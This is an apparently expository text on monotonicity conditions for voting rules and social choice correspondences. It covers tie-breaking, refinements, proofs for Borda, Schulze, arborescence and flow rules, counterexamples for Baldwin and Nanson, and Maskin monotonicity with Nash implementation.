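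Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, use the name for yet another condition. In their version, if a winner x rises above another winner y on some ballot, x must remain a winner and y must drop out. The change from Q is consistent with this condition, because c rises above a, c stays and a drops out, but it violates no-new-winners, because b becomes a winner. They use their condition to extend May's theorem to three or more alternatives, on profiles that have a Condorcet winner. On these profiles, electing the Condorcet winner is the only rule that satisfies May's three conditions together with John Nash's independence condition, under which removing losing alternatives does not change the result.

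### Sanver and Zwicker's three methods

Sanver and Zwicker (2012), in *Monotonicity properties and their adaptation to irresolute social choice rules*, look for a systematic way to choose among the three versions. They take six properties of single-winner rules and extend each to correspondences by three general methods. One of the six is Maskin monotonicity, and the table gives the other five. In the table, "gains" means that the voter prefers the new winner.

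| Property | What it requires of a single-winner rule | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproofness | No voter gains by submitting a false ranking | tame |
| Half-way monotonicity | No voter gains by turning their ranking upside down | tame |
| Participation | No voter gains by staying at home | tame |
| One-way monotonicity | If a voter with ranking R gains by submitting S, a voter with ranking S does not gain by submitting R | normal |
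| Monotonicity | A winner that improves still wins | normal |

The methods are:

- Set extension: compare the old and new sets of winners with a preference extension, in particular one based on Gärdenfors's sure-thing principle.
- Agenda: break ties by a fixed priority order and apply the original property to the resulting single-winner rule.
- "T-a-t": rephrase the property so that it considers only two alternatives at a time.

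Sanver and Zwicker find that the three methods are equivalent for the properties they call tame. All tame properties are normal, but for normal properties that are not tame, set extension can give a different result from the other two methods or make no sense. Maskin monotonicity is not a normal property.

For strategyproofness, we can show the equivalence directly. Let X be the set of winners when a voter is truthful and Y the set when the voter lies. The agenda method requires that lying not help under any priority order. Lying helps under some order exactly when the voter ranks some y in Y above some x in X, and X and Y do not both contain x and y. If x is missing from Y, the order that starts x, y picks x from X and y from Y. If y is missing from X, the order that starts y, x also picks x from X and y from Y. So two alternatives are always enough to show a violation. The condition that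 no such pair exists is the same as the preference extension with the unknown chair, which Endriss attributes to Gärdenfors.

Monotonicity is different because it does not mention voters' preferences, so it is not obvious how to apply a preference extension to it. Requiring that the voter who raises x not prefer the old set fails to catch the problem on Q. The third voter ranks b above a both before and after the swap, so replacing a by b counts as an improvement for that voter under the extension that Brandt and Brill name after Gärdenfors. But the voter's ranking of a and b does not show whether the swap hurt c's chances, which was the question.

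The agenda method does answer it. Sanver and Zwicker favor Peleg's version, no-new-winners, and tie-breaking gives a good reason to agree with them.

### Breaking ties with a fixed priority order

Suppose a correspondence satisfies no-new-winners, and a fixed ranking of the alternatives decides every tie. Then the resulting single-winner rule is monotonic:

1. Let x be the final winner. Then x is in W and has higher priority than everything else in W.
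2. Let x improve. By no-new-winners, x is in W′ and W′ ⊆ W.
3. So x still has higher priority than everything else in W′, and it wins again.

The last step can fail if a rule satisfies only winner-stays, because W′ may contain a new alternative with higher priority than x. This happens with the uncovered set when the priority order is b, c, a, d. On Q, the tied alternatives are a, c and d, so c wins. After the third voter moves c above a, the tied alternatives are b, c and d, so b wins. So c loses because a voter ranked it higher, although the uncovered set itself satisfies winner-stays.

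A different priority order would have avoided this failure, but for any correspondence that violates no-new-winners, some order fails. If x drops out of the winning set when it improves, an order with x first fails. If a new winner w appears, an order with w first and x second fails. In both cases, x wins before the improvement and loses afterwards. A correspondence therefore satisfies no-new-winners if and only if every priority order turns it into a monotonic single-winner rule.

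The proof also covers a chair who votes and picks the tied alternative they rank highest. If the chair ranked x above the rest of W, they still do after x improves, whether or not the chair was the voter who raised it.

A lottery needs a slightly different argument. Suppose each alternative has a fixed weight, and its chance in a tie is its share of the total weight of the tied alternatives. Under no-new-winners, that total cannot grow when x improves, so x's chance cannot fall. With winner-stays it can. If b has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, c's chance on Q falls from 1/3 to 1/5 after the swap. (With equal weights it stays at 1/3.)

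Winner-stays may be enough if the outcome is a shortlist and candidates care only about being on it. If someone has to pick one candidate from the set, no-new-winners is the safer requirement.

### Efficiency survives any selection

The method of picking one winner matters much less for efficiency. Under exclusion, even an arbitrary choice among the tied alternatives is efficient. Bubboloni and Gori put this in terms of refinements, which always choose a subset of a correspondence's winners. A resolute refinement always chooses exactly one. Every refinement of an efficient correspondence is efficient.

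A resolute refinement need not inherit monotonicity, even if the correspondence satisfies no-new-winners. The Pareto correspondence satisfies it because when an undominated x moves up, x remains undominated and every dominated alternative is still dominated by the same alternatives as before. With a tie-breaker, instant runoff is a resolute refinement of the Pareto correspondence, since a dominated alternative has no first places as long as the alternative that dominates it remains, and so cannot win. Instant runoff therefore inherits efficiency but not monotonicity. In the earlier example with 17 voters, a loses because two voters ranked it higher. This happens because instant runoff's choice among the undominated alternatives depends on the ballots rather than on a fixed order, and raising a changes that choice.

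Positive responsiveness rules this out. If x is the final winner and improves, the new set of winners is {x}, so no tie remains to break. Borda is positively responsive, so every way of breaking its ties gives a monotonic single-winner rule, even if the method differs from profile to profile. This is the main practical argument for positive responsiveness, but the condition excludes many familiar rules. Plurality, for example, fails it because the result does not change when a voter moves a tied winner from third place to second.

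### One winner without losing symmetry

Breaking ties by a fixed priority order or a designated voter loses some symmetry. *Breaking ties in collective decision-making* warns that choosing a rule for its good properties is pointless if an unsuitable tie-breaker then spoils many of them. By Moulin's theorem, however, an efficient single-winner rule usually cannot be both anonymous and neutral.

One response is to require a unique winner only in elections without the symmetries that force a tie, such as those in which no two pairs of alternatives have the same margin. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) considers rules that meet this weaker requirement.

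Bubboloni and Gori instead keep a single winner everywhere and relax the symmetry. They divide the voters into subcommittees and the alternatives into classes. The rule must treat voters alike within each subcommittee and alternatives alike within each class, but may favor one group over another. They prove that the sizes of the groups decide what is possible:

- If no prime number up to the size of the largest class divides the size of every subcommittee, then every correspondence with these symmetries has a resolute refinement that keeps them.
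- If some such prime does, then no efficient correspondence has one.

With one subcommittee and one class, this is Moulin's theorem, which rules out the case of three voters and four alternatives. But if the four alternatives are two internal and two external job applicants, the largest class has two members. Because 2 does not divide 3, the refinement treats all three voters alike and does not favor either applicant within a class.

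A committee with a president always passes. The president forms a subcommittee of one, and no prime divides 1, so all the alternatives can be in one class. A simple construction in this case is to let the president's ballot break the ties. The result is also monotonic if the original correspondence satisfies no-new-winners, by the argument about the chair.

The impossibility half of the theorem uses the Condorcet cycle again. Suppose a prime p divides every subcommittee's size and some class has at least p alternatives. Every ballot can then rank the same p alternatives from that class at the top, with equal numbers of voters in each subcommittee using each of the p rotations of their order. This profile gives no basis for preferring any one of the p alternatives to another, and efficiency excludes all other alternatives.

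The positive half depends on showing that symmetry never forces a tie. Suppose renaming some alternatives and reordering voters within their subcommittees leaves the profile unchanged. Repeating the renaming a suitable number of times gives one that moves alternatives only in cycles of some prime length p, where p is at most the size of the largest class. A renaming that moves any alternative changes every ranking, so this one must permute the ballots in each subcommittee in cycles of length p. Then p divides the size of every subcommittee, which contradicts the condition.

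We can now build the refinement by grouping profiles that differ only by permitted renamings, choosing any of the tied winners on one profile in each group, and copying that choice to the group's other profiles with the names changed. With five voters, three alternatives and full symmetry, the 7,776 profiles form only 42 groups. Each group with a tie allows a free choice, so there can be very many refinements.

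Bubboloni and Gori also study immunity to the reversal bias, which means that a sole winner never remains the sole winner when every voter reverses their ballot. If the original correspondence has this property, a refinement can keep it too under almost the same condition, except that at least one subcommittee must have an odd number of members even if every class has only one alternative. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and the Pareto correspondence are always immune, but maximin is not, for example with six voters and four alternatives.

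Their theorem does not guarantee monotonicity, and symmetric tie-breaking can make a monotonic rule non-monotonic. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* proposes a tie-breaker that considers only rankings whose number of supporters no other ranking shares, and uses the most popular of these to decide the tie. In large random elections, this preserves anonymity and neutrality far more reliably than using a fixed order or a designated voter. For scoring rules such as Borda and plurality, the worst-case chance of a violation with n voters falls no faster than 1/√n when a fixed order or designated voter breaks ties. With four alternatives, it falls at least as fast as 1/n⁶ under the new tie-breaker.

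But consider plurality, which satisfies no-new-winners, with seven voters:

| Ranking | Voters before | Voters after |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 3 |
| bac | 2 | 3 |
| bca | 1 | 0 |
| cba | 1 | 1 |

Alternatives a and b tie with three first places each, both before and after one voter changes their ranking. Before the change, abc has the most supporters among the rankings whose number of supporters is unique, so a wins. Then the voter who ranked bca moves a up to second place. Now abc and bac have three supporters each, and the only ranking with a unique number of supporters is cba. It puts b above a, so raising a has made b win instead of a.

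Doğan and Giritligil (2015), in *Anonymous and Neutral Social Choice*, study this conflict. They give a tie-breaking procedure that preserves anonymity and neutrality, and compare the conditions under which it and conventional tie-breakers produce monotonic results.

There is no conflict when the rule is positively responsive. For example, Bubboloni and Gori's theorem shows that Borda's rule has an anonymous and neutral resolute refinement whenever Moulin's condition holds, as it does with seven voters and three alternatives. This refinement is efficient because Borda's rule is efficient, and monotonic because every resolute refinement of a positively responsive rule is monotonic.

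## Testing a network rule for monotonicity

To test a network rule for monotonicity, we first need to know what an improvement on the ballots does to the capacities.

### What an improvement does to the network

When x improves, it only moves up and the other alternatives keep their order. Therefore:

- c(x,y) rises or stays the same for every y.
- c(y,x) falls or stays the same for every y.
- No other capacity changes.

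A network rule is monotonic if a winner x still wins after any change of this kind. Gori uses this translation to apply a theorem about networks to ballots. If a rule is monotonic on networks, the correspondence it gives on profiles satisfies winner-stays monotonicity. The same holds if the rule receives only the majority digraph, because an improvement of x can only add arcs out of x or remove arcs into x.

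When x passes y on one ballot, c(x,y) rises by 1 and c(y,x) falls by 1. The network condition covers this change, but it also covers a change to only one of these numbers, which no change to complete rankings can produce. This makes proofs easier, because they can change one arc at a time, even if no set of ballots produces the networks in between.

A table of margins is enough to show that a rule based on margins violates monotonicity. Lifting x past y on a ballot that ranks y immediately above x raises x's margin over y by 2. If there is no such ballot, we can add one together with its reverse, which leaves every margin unchanged. So we can choose margins, all even or all odd, for which x wins, add 2 to one of x's margins, and check whether x still wins.

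### Rules that elect the highest score

For rules based on scores, we only have to compare gains. Suppose that whenever a winner x improves, no other alternative's score rises by more than x's. Then x still has the highest score. Any alternative that ties with x afterwards gained no more than x did, so it was already tied with x, and the rule satisfies no-new-winners. If every other alternative gains strictly less than x, x wins alone and the rule is positively responsive.

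The earlier proofs for Borda and maximin take this form. Copeland's rule also satisfies no-new-winners, because x's score cannot fall and no other score can rise.

Kemeny's rule also fits this pattern. It scores an alternative by the weight of the heaviest ranking with that alternative on top. When x passes y on one ballot, every ranking that places x above y gains 1 and every other ranking loses 1. Every ranking with x on top therefore gains 1, and no ranking gains more, so Kemeny's rule satisfies no-new-winners.

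No-new-winners applies only when a winner rises. When a loser rises, another loser can become a winner even under Borda's rule. Shvydun (2015) gives an example in *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* with the ballots acb, abc, bac and bac. The Borda scores of a, b and c are 6, 5 and 1, so a wins. If the first voter moves c above a, the scores become 5, 5 and 2, and b joins a as a winner although no voter moved b.

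### The flow rule

The flow rule compares alternatives in pairs, so the proof has to follow the flow in both directions. Let x be a winner that improves, let y be any other alternative, and write φ′ for the flow after the change. Bubboloni and Gori combine two bounds:

1. φ′(x,y) is at least φ(x,y) plus the rise in c(x,y). A path from x to y never uses an arc into x, so all the old arc-disjoint paths remain. Each new link from x to y is one more path.
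2. φ′(y,x) is at most φ(y,x) minus the fall in c(y,x). Take a smallest cut S from y to x in the old network. Since x is outside S, no arc out of x counts toward the cut's capacity, so none of the capacities that do count has risen. The arc y→x is one of them, so the capacity of S has fallen by at least as much as c(y,x).

The difference φ(x,y) − φ(y,x) was at least 0 for every y because x won. None of these differences has fallen, so x still wins.

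On profile P, a is the only winner, with φ(a,d) = 4 and φ(d,a) = 3. If the third voter changes dabc to adbc, c(a,d) rises from 1 to 2 and c(d,a) falls from 2 to 1. The bounds give φ′(a,d) ≥ 5 and φ′(d,a) ≤ 2, and both hold with equality here.

The two bounds guarantee a strict lead only over the alternatives that x has passed. On an unbalanced network, x can remain tied with another alternative. But on ballots without ties, the flow rule is Borda's rule, so any improvement makes a winner the only winner.

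Gori reported in 2023 that the flow rule applied to the majority digraph is also monotonic. This follows from the same two bounds, because the digraph is a network with capacities of 0 and 1.

### Schulze's rule

*The Schulze Method of Voting* lists monotonicity among the properties of Schulze's rule. Winner-stays follows from comparing path strengths. Improving x can only strengthen arcs out of x and weaken arcs into x. A path from x to y uses no arc into x, so none of its arcs weakens and s(x,y) cannot fall. A path from y to x uses no arc out of x, so s(y,x) cannot rise. If s(x,y) ≥ s(y,x) held before x improved, it therefore still holds.

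Schulze's rule also satisfies no-new-winners, but this is harder to prove because an improvement of x can strengthen a path between two other alternatives. Suppose w was losing before the improvement. If s(x,w) was greater than s(w,x), it still is, and w still loses. Otherwise, since x was a winner, the two strengths had the same value, t. Some third alternative v then had s(v,w) > s(w,v). Let p = s(v,w).

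1. First, t < p. Suppose instead that t ≥ p. Going from v to x by way of w gives s(v,x) ≥ p. Since x wins, s(x,v) ≥ s(v,x) ≥ p. Going from w to v by way of x then gives s(w,v) ≥ p, which contradicts s(w,v) < p.
2. A strongest path from v to w cannot visit x, because no path from x to w is stronger than t. The improvement changes only arcs into and out of x, so this path still has strength p.
3. After the improvement, a path from w to v that avoids x is as weak as before, so its strength is below p. A path that visits x begins with a path from w to x, whose strength is still at most t, which is also below p.

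So v is still ahead of w, and w still loses.

The top cycle satisfies no-new-winners for a simpler reason. Its members all beat everything outside the cycle, and they still do after one of them, x, improves, so no outsider can enter. x cannot drop out either. If a smaller set without x beat everything outside it after the improvement, that set would also have done so before, when x was weaker.

### Arborescences

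An alternative's score under the arborescence rule is the weight of the heaviest tree rooted at it. Lowering the weight of an arc into x cannot make x lose if it was winning. No tree rooted at x contains such an arc, so x's score stays the same, and no other score rises.

Raising an arc x→z is harder because trees with other roots can contain x→z and gain weight from it, while the heaviest tree rooted at x may not contain it. Gori resolves this by exchanging arcs between two trees. Let D be a heaviest tree rooted at x, and let E be a tree with a different root w that contains x→z. Let S consist of z and everything below it in E. For each member of S, Gori swaps the arc that enters it in D with the arc that enters it in E, which turns D into D′ and E into E′.

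- D′ is a tree rooted at x. From x, the arc x→z and the arcs of E lead to every member of S. To reach an alternative outside S, follow the path from x in D. If that path passes through S, replace everything up to its last member of S by the new route.
- E′ is a tree rooted at w. No arc of E leaves S, so the paths in E from w to alternatives outside S never enter S, and the exchange leaves them unchanged. To reach a member of S, take the path to it in D, starting from the last alternative outside S. There is already a path from w to that alternative.
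- D′ and E′ together contain the same arcs as D and E together, so their total weight is the same.

For an example on P, let x be a and z be d. Let D be a→b→c→d, with weight 7, and let E be c→a→d→b, with weight 4. Then S contains b and d. After the exchange, D′ is a→d→b→c, with weight 5, and E′ is the tree with arcs c→a, a→b and c→d, with weight 6. The pairs D, E and D′, E′ both have total weight 11.

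Since D is a heaviest tree in the whole network, E′ weighs no more than D, so D′ weighs at least as much as E. If we choose E to be a heaviest tree containing x→z, this shows that one of the heaviest such trees is rooted at x.

If c(x,z) increases, every tree containing x→z gains the same amount of weight, and every other tree keeps its weight. The new heaviest tree is therefore either one of the old heaviest trees or one of the heaviest trees containing x→z. In both cases, an equally heavy tree is rooted at x, so x still wins. Repeating the argument one arc at a time covers every improvement of x. Gori reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 helped substantially to complete this proof.

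Gori's theorem states only that x remains a winner, but the exchange also proves no-new-winners. If w was losing, E′ weighs strictly less than D, so D′ weighs strictly more than E. Every tree rooted at w that contains x→z is therefore lighter than some tree rooted at x that also contains x→z. Trees rooted at w that omit x→z are lighter than D. So w still loses after c(x,z) rises.

### Baldwin's rule can punish a winner for rising

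Baldwin's rule, which Shvydun calls the inverse Borda procedure, repeatedly drops the alternative with the lowest Borda score. It is a network rule, because after each deletion the new scores are the row sums of the smaller capacity table. But it is not monotonic. Take 17 voters, three of whom change their ballots:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | abc | abc |
| 4 | bca | bca |
| 3 | cab | cab |
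| 3 | cba | cab |

Before the change, the Borda scores of a, b and c are 17, 18 and 16. The rule drops c, and a beats b by 10 to 7. Then the last three voters move a above b, and this makes a lose. The scores become 20, 15 and 16, so the rule drops b, and c beats a by 10 to 7.

The capacity c(a,b) rises from 10 to 13, c(b,a) falls from 7 to 4, and the other capacities stay the same. Alternative a can win only if it faces b in the last round, because it beats b and loses to c. When a passes b on three ballots, b loses three points and is eliminated, which leaves a facing c. If the voters change their ballots one at a time, a still wins after the first change, and b and c tie for last place after the second.

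Shvydun tests 28 choice procedures for winner-stays monotonicity and finds that five fail: Baldwin's rule, Nanson's rule, instant runoff, the two-round runoff and Coombs's rule, which drops the alternative that the most voters rank last. All five eliminate alternatives in rounds, so raising a winner can change which opponents it meets later.

Nanson's rule drops every alternative whose Borda score is not above the average, and repeats until the remaining scores are equal. With three alternatives, it cannot fail the way Baldwin's rule does. If a wins after the rule drops c in the first round, c's score was at most average. Raising a cannot increase c's score or change the average, so the rule drops c again. Then a is either the only one left or faces b, which it still beats.

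With four alternatives, a single swap can make Nanson's rule fail. Consider 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | abcd |
| 3 | cadb |
| 2 | bcda |
| 1 | dabc |
| 1 | dbac |
| 1 | dbca |

The scores of a, b, c and d are 18, 17, 17 and 14, and the average is 16.5, so the rule drops d. Among the remaining three, a and b each score 12 and c scores 9, so the rule drops c, and a beats b by 7 to 4. Now the voter whose ranking is dbac moves a above b. The scores become 19, 16, 17 and 14. The rule drops both b and d in the first round, and c beats a by 6 to 5.

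### Monotonic rules that can gain a new winner

As shown earlier, the uncovered set satisfies winner-stays but not the stronger condition, no-new-winners. The same is true of Split Cycle, and of Ranked Pairs and River if they return every alternative that wins under some order of the tied arcs.

For Split Cycle, the proof of winner-stays is close to the one for Schulze's rule. When x improves, the margins over x do not grow, and the paths from x back to the alternatives that beat it do not weaken.

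Suppose x wins under Ranked Pairs for some order of the arcs, so the procedure accepts no arc into x. It then accepts every majority arc out of x, since only a path leading back to x could rule one out. If x→y moves earlier in the order, it still cannot complete a cycle, so it blocks no other arc. The procedure rejected each arc into x because a path from x already led to that arc's starting point. Those paths remain, so the procedure still rejects those arcs.

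River needs a little more care, because x→y, when considered earlier, can replace another arc into y. Comparing the two runs arc by arc shows that, at every stage, x can reach every alternative it could reach in the original run. River therefore still rejects every arc into x.

One example with nine voters shows that all three rules can gain a new winner:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
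| 3 | adbc | adbc |
| 2 | cdab | cdab |
| 1 | cdab | cadb |
| 2 | bcad | bcad |
| 1 | bdca | bdca |

Initially, the majority arcs a→b, b→c, c→a and d→b have margins of 3, and a→d and c→d have margins of 1. Split Cycle elects a, c and d. It rejects b because d beats b by 3, while every path from b to d ends with an arc of margin 1. Then one voter moves a above d, which raises the margin of a→d to 3. Every arc on the path b→c→a→d now has a margin of 3, so b joins a, c and d as a winner.

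Ranked Pairs and River return the same sets. Before the change, b cannot win under any order, because no arcs can complete a cycle with d→b until the procedures reach the arcs of margin 1. After the change, both procedures reject d→b and a→b under an order that begins b→c, c→a, a→d, so b wins.

This matters when a fixed priority order breaks ties. If the order is b, a, c, d, the final winner is a before the change and b after it, so a loses because a voter ranked it higher.

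Schulze's rule avoids this problem because a is not one of its winners before the change. The path d→b→c→a has strength 3, while a's paths to d have strength 1, so d is ahead of a. Split Cycle uses only direct defeats, and d does not beat a directly.

For Ranked Pairs and River, the example depends on equal margins. When all margins differ, each of these rules returns one winner, and winner-stays and no-new-winners require the same thing as long as the margins remain different. In large elections, the failure therefore matters mainly for Split Cycle, which can return several winners even without equal margins.

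### Few rules are positively responsive

A single swap on P is enough to show that most of these rules are not positively responsive. Let the first voter move c above b, changing abcd to acbd. Maximin, Schulze and the arborescence rule elected a, c and d before the swap, and they still do:

- Under maximin, c's lowest entry is c(c,a) = 1, which the swap does not affect, so a, c and d all still score 1.
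- Under Schulze, the cycle a→c→d→a has a capacity of 2 on every arc, so these three alternatives still have equally strong paths to one another.
- The heaviest trees rooted at a, c and d still weigh 7. For example, c→d→a→b does not use the arc c→b that the swap strengthened.

The same swap shows that the uncovered set, Split Cycle, Ranked Pairs and River are not positively responsive, since they also return a, c and d both before and after it. After the swap, the top cycle no longer includes b but still includes a and d alongside c.

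Kemeny's rule needs a different example because it elects only d on P. Suppose five voters cast the ballots abc, bac, bca, cab and cab. The rankings abc, bca and cab tie for the greatest weight, 8, so all three alternatives win. If the second voter changes bac to abc, the weights of abc and cab both rise to 9 because both rankings place a above b, and c remains tied with a.

Weak positive responsiveness is easier to satisfy because it applies only when a voter moves a winner x from last place to first. Maximin and Kemeny's rule both satisfy it. Under Kemeny's rule with m alternatives, such a move adds m − 1 to the weight of every ranking with x on top. Any other ranking gains less, because it has at least one alternative above x.

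The arborescence rule also satisfies the weak condition. Suppose x is a winner and the weight of every arc out of x rises by 1. By Gori's theorem, x is still the root of a heaviest tree. If the weight of every arc into x then falls by 1, each tree with a different root loses 1, because it contains exactly one arc into x. The trees rooted at x lose nothing, so x is now the only winner.

Schulze's rule does not satisfy even the weak condition, as another example with nine voters shows:

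| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | dabc | dabc |
| 3 | cabd | cabd |
| 1 | dbca | dbca |
| 1 | bcad | bcad |
| 1 | bdca | abdc |

At first, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 6 to 3. Alternative d beats a and c but loses to b, each by 5 to 4. Both the Schulze rule and the arborescence rule return all four alternatives. Then the last voter moves a from last place to first. Under the arborescence rule, a tree rooted at a now has weight 18, and no tree with another root weighs more than 17, so a wins alone. Under the Schulze rule, a and d still tie, because the strongest path from a to d is the direct arc, with 5 votes, and the path d→c→a also has strength 5.

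This gives the arborescence rule an advantage in small committees, where ties are common and a voter might expect to break one by moving an alternative from last to first.

The table shows which versions of monotonicity each rule satisfies on profiles without ties on ballots.

| Rule | Winner-stays | No-new-winners | Positive responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, flow | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin, Copeland, Kemeny | yes | yes | no |
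| Schulze, arborescence | yes | yes | no |
| Top cycle | yes | yes | no |
| Uncovered set (no majority ties) | yes | no | no |
| Split Cycle | yes | no | no |
| Ranked Pairs, River (all tie-breaks) | yes | no | no |
| Baldwin, Nanson | no | no | no |

These arguments do not settle whether Stable Voting satisfies winner-stays or no-new-winners. Its definition compares elections in which different alternatives have withdrawn, so raising a winner can change the results of several smaller elections, and a proof would have to account for all of these changes together.

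## When other alternatives move too: Maskin monotonicity and set-monotonicity

The versions of monotonicity so far concern a winner that rises while the other alternatives keep their order. Two stronger conditions also cover changes in which voters reorder the other alternatives. Maskin monotonicity determines whether a rule's winners can be the equilibrium outcomes of a game, and set-monotonicity protects a rule against some kinds of strategic voting.

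### Maskin monotonicity

Suppose x wins and the ballots then change, but each voter still ranks x above every alternative they previously ranked below it. A correspondence satisfies Maskin monotonicity if x still wins after every such change. Voters may reorder the alternatives above x, reorder those below it, or move alternatives from above x to below it.

Maskin monotonicity implies no-new-winners. Suppose x passes y on one ballot, and let w be a third alternative. Nothing moves above w in this swap or in its reverse, so w wins after the swap if and only if it won before. The swap can therefore change the set of winners only by adding x, removing y, or both.

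To test the main network rules, let the first voter in profile P swap c and d, and then let the second voter do the same:

- P: abcd, cdab, dabc
- P1: abdc, cdab, dabc
- P2: abdc, dcab, dabc

Neither change moves anything above a, because the first voter ranks a first throughout and the second ranks both c and d above a throughout. All of a's capacities stay the same. But d beats every other alternative by 2 to 1 in P1, and it also beats them all in P2.

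| Rule | P | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | a, d | d | d |
| Maximin, Schulze, arborescence | a, c, d | d | d |
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | d | d |
| Borda | a | a, d | d |

Every rule in the table drops a and so violates Maskin monotonicity. Borda drops a only after both changes. The first raises d's score from 5 to 6, which ties a's, and the second raises it to 7.

Every Condorcet-consistent rule fails Maskin monotonicity for three voters and three alternatives. Take the Condorcet cycle abc, bca, cab and suppose that a is among the winners. If the second voter changes bca to cba, nothing moves above a, which was already last on that ballot. But c now beats both a and b by 2 to 1, so the rule must elect c alone. If b or c wins instead, the voter who ranks it last can swap the other two in the same way. Choosing among tied winners doesn't avoid the failure, because any refinement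 of a Condorcet-consistent rule is also Condorcet-consistent.

### Why the condition matters for equilibrium

Suppose an election's designers don't know the voters' preferences and expect voters to act strategically. They can choose a mechanism, which specifies the messages each voter may send and the outcome for every combination of messages. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no voter can get a better outcome by changing only their own message. A mechanism Nash-implements a correspondence if, for every preference profile, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the correspondence's winners.

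*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999, first circulated in 1977) studied which correspondences have such a mechanism and showed that Maskin monotonicity is necessary. Suppose some mechanism implemented Schulze's rule. At P, it would need an equilibrium with outcome a, so a voter who changed only their own message could reach only outcomes that they rank no higher than a. When preferences change to P1, each voter still ranks those outcomes no higher than a, so the same messages are still an equilibrium with outcome a. But Schulze's rule elects only d at P1, so no mechanism can implement it.

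With at least three voters, Maskin monotonicity is sufficient if the rule also satisfies no veto power, which requires x to win whenever all voters, or all but one, rank it first. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, give a mechanism that proves this. Each voter announces an alternative, a full preference profile and a whole number from 1 to n:

1. If all voters announce the same alternative x and the same profile, and x wins on that profile, the outcome is x.
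2. If all but one do so, the dissenter gets the alternative they announced, provided that the profile announced by the others shows the dissenter ranking it no higher than x. Otherwise the outcome is x.
3. In all other cases, the sum of the numbers determines which voter's alternative is the outcome.

If x wins on the true profile, it is an equilibrium for everyone to announce x and that profile, because a dissenter can get only alternatives that they like no better than x. Every equilibrium must also produce a true winner. Suppose the voters all announce x and the same false profile in equilibrium. Then nobody prefers any alternative that the second rule would let them have to x. So everything a voter ranks below x in the false profile is also below x in their true ranking, and x is a true winner by Maskin monotonicity. If the voters disagree, at least n − 1 of them could obtain their favorite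 by choosing a suitable number. In equilibrium, the outcome must therefore already be the favorite of each of these voters, so it is a true winner by no veto power.

Some ordinary rules, such as Borda's, violate no veto power. Suppose two voters rank badc and a third ranks acdb. No veto power requires b to be chosen, because all but one of the voters rank it first, but Borda's rule chooses a, which scores 7 to b's 6. Neutral rules do not need this condition to be Nash-implementable, however. Moulin proved in 1983 that, with three or more voters who may submit any ranking, a neutral correspondence is Nash-implementable if and only if it satisfies Maskin monotonicity.

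The theory assumes that all voters know one another's preferences, which is plausible for a small committee but not for a public election. Maskin and Sjostrom add that its mechanisms are not meant to be realistic. Designers can also implement many rules that violate Maskin monotonicity if they assume more about how people play, for example that voters never send a message when a different one would never leave them worse off and would sometimes leave them better off. Having voters move one after another also helps designers implement such rules. A violation of Maskin monotonicity therefore rules out one kind of implementation, but it doesn't mean that the rule responds perversely to support.

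Nash implementation is much more limited with two voters. If any ranking is possible, a Nash-implementable correspondence that excludes dominated alternatives must be dictatorial. In bargaining, *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) gives an example in which its two-person compromise rule violates Maskin monotonicity, so no mechanism can Nash-implement that rule.

### Where Maskin monotonicity does hold

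On ballots without ties, the Pareto correspondence satisfies Maskin monotonicity. If x is undominated, then for every other y some voter ranks x above y, and that voter still does if nothing moves above x.

A less permissive network rule also works. With n voters and m alternatives, let x lose exactly when more than n(m − 1)/m voters prefer the same alternative y to x. With 100 voters and four alternatives, that means at least 76. If nothing moves above x, the number of voters who prefer y to x cannot grow, so the rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity. It is also efficient, because if y dominates x, all n voters prefer y to x, and x loses.

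This rule always has a winner. If every alternative lost, moving from each one to an alternative that defeats it would eventually complete a cycle of at most m steps. Fewer than n/m voters would disagree with each step, so fewer than n would disagree with one or more steps. At least one voter would then agree with every step, which is impossible because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

Both rules avoid the problem by allowing large ties, which a single-winner rule cannot do. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1977 that a single-winner rule must be dictatorial if it satisfies Maskin monotonicity on all rankings and at least three alternatives can win.

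Maskin monotonicity also implies efficiency for any rule that elects an alternative alone whenever every voter ranks it first. Suppose x dominates y but y wins. If every voter moves x to the top of their ballot, nothing new rises above y, because x was already above y on every ballot. By Maskin monotonicity, y must still win. But every voter now ranks x first, so x must be the only winner, which is a contradiction.

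When ballots can contain ties, Maskin monotonicity conflicts with the stricter form of efficiency, which excludes weakly dominated alternatives. Suppose the voters share no favorite and a is a winner. Then some voter prefers another alternative b to a. Suppose all the other voters change their ballots to tie b with a. Nothing has moved strictly above a, so Maskin monotonicity requires that a still win, but b now weakly dominates a.

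Another way to satisfy the condition is to restrict which ballots can occur. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) proves that if every possible profile has a Condorcet winner, all Condorcet-consistent rules satisfy Maskin monotonicity. This is because the Condorcet winner still beats every other alternative if nothing moves above it. In *Preference domains and the monotonicity of condorcet extensions*, Healy and Peress (2015) found that the condition fails on every domain between this domain and the set of all profiles.

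For Borda's rule, the suitable domains look different. *Nash implementable domains for the Borda count* starts from a fixed ranking and its rotations, such as abc, bca and cab, and builds larger domains from these by nesting. The three rotations show why this works. If a wins, a ballot can change without moving anything above a in only three ways:

| Change | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
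|---|---|---|---|
| bca to cab | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| bca to abc | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| cab to abc | +1 | +1 | −2 |

No alternative gains more than a, so a still wins. The change from bca to cba, which caused the problem above, is impossible because cba is not in the domain.

### Set-monotonicity

Maskin monotonicity applies to each winner separately. Brandt (2010), in *Group-Strategyproof Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, introduced set-monotonicity, a variant that applies to the whole set of winners. It requires this set to be "invariant under the weakening of unchosen alternatives". On ballots without ties, this means that if some alternative passes a losing alternative b on a ballot, the set of winners must not change.

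Borda's rule fails on both changes to P. In each, d passes the losing alternative c, but the winners change from {a} to {a, d} in the first and from {a, d} to {d} in the second.

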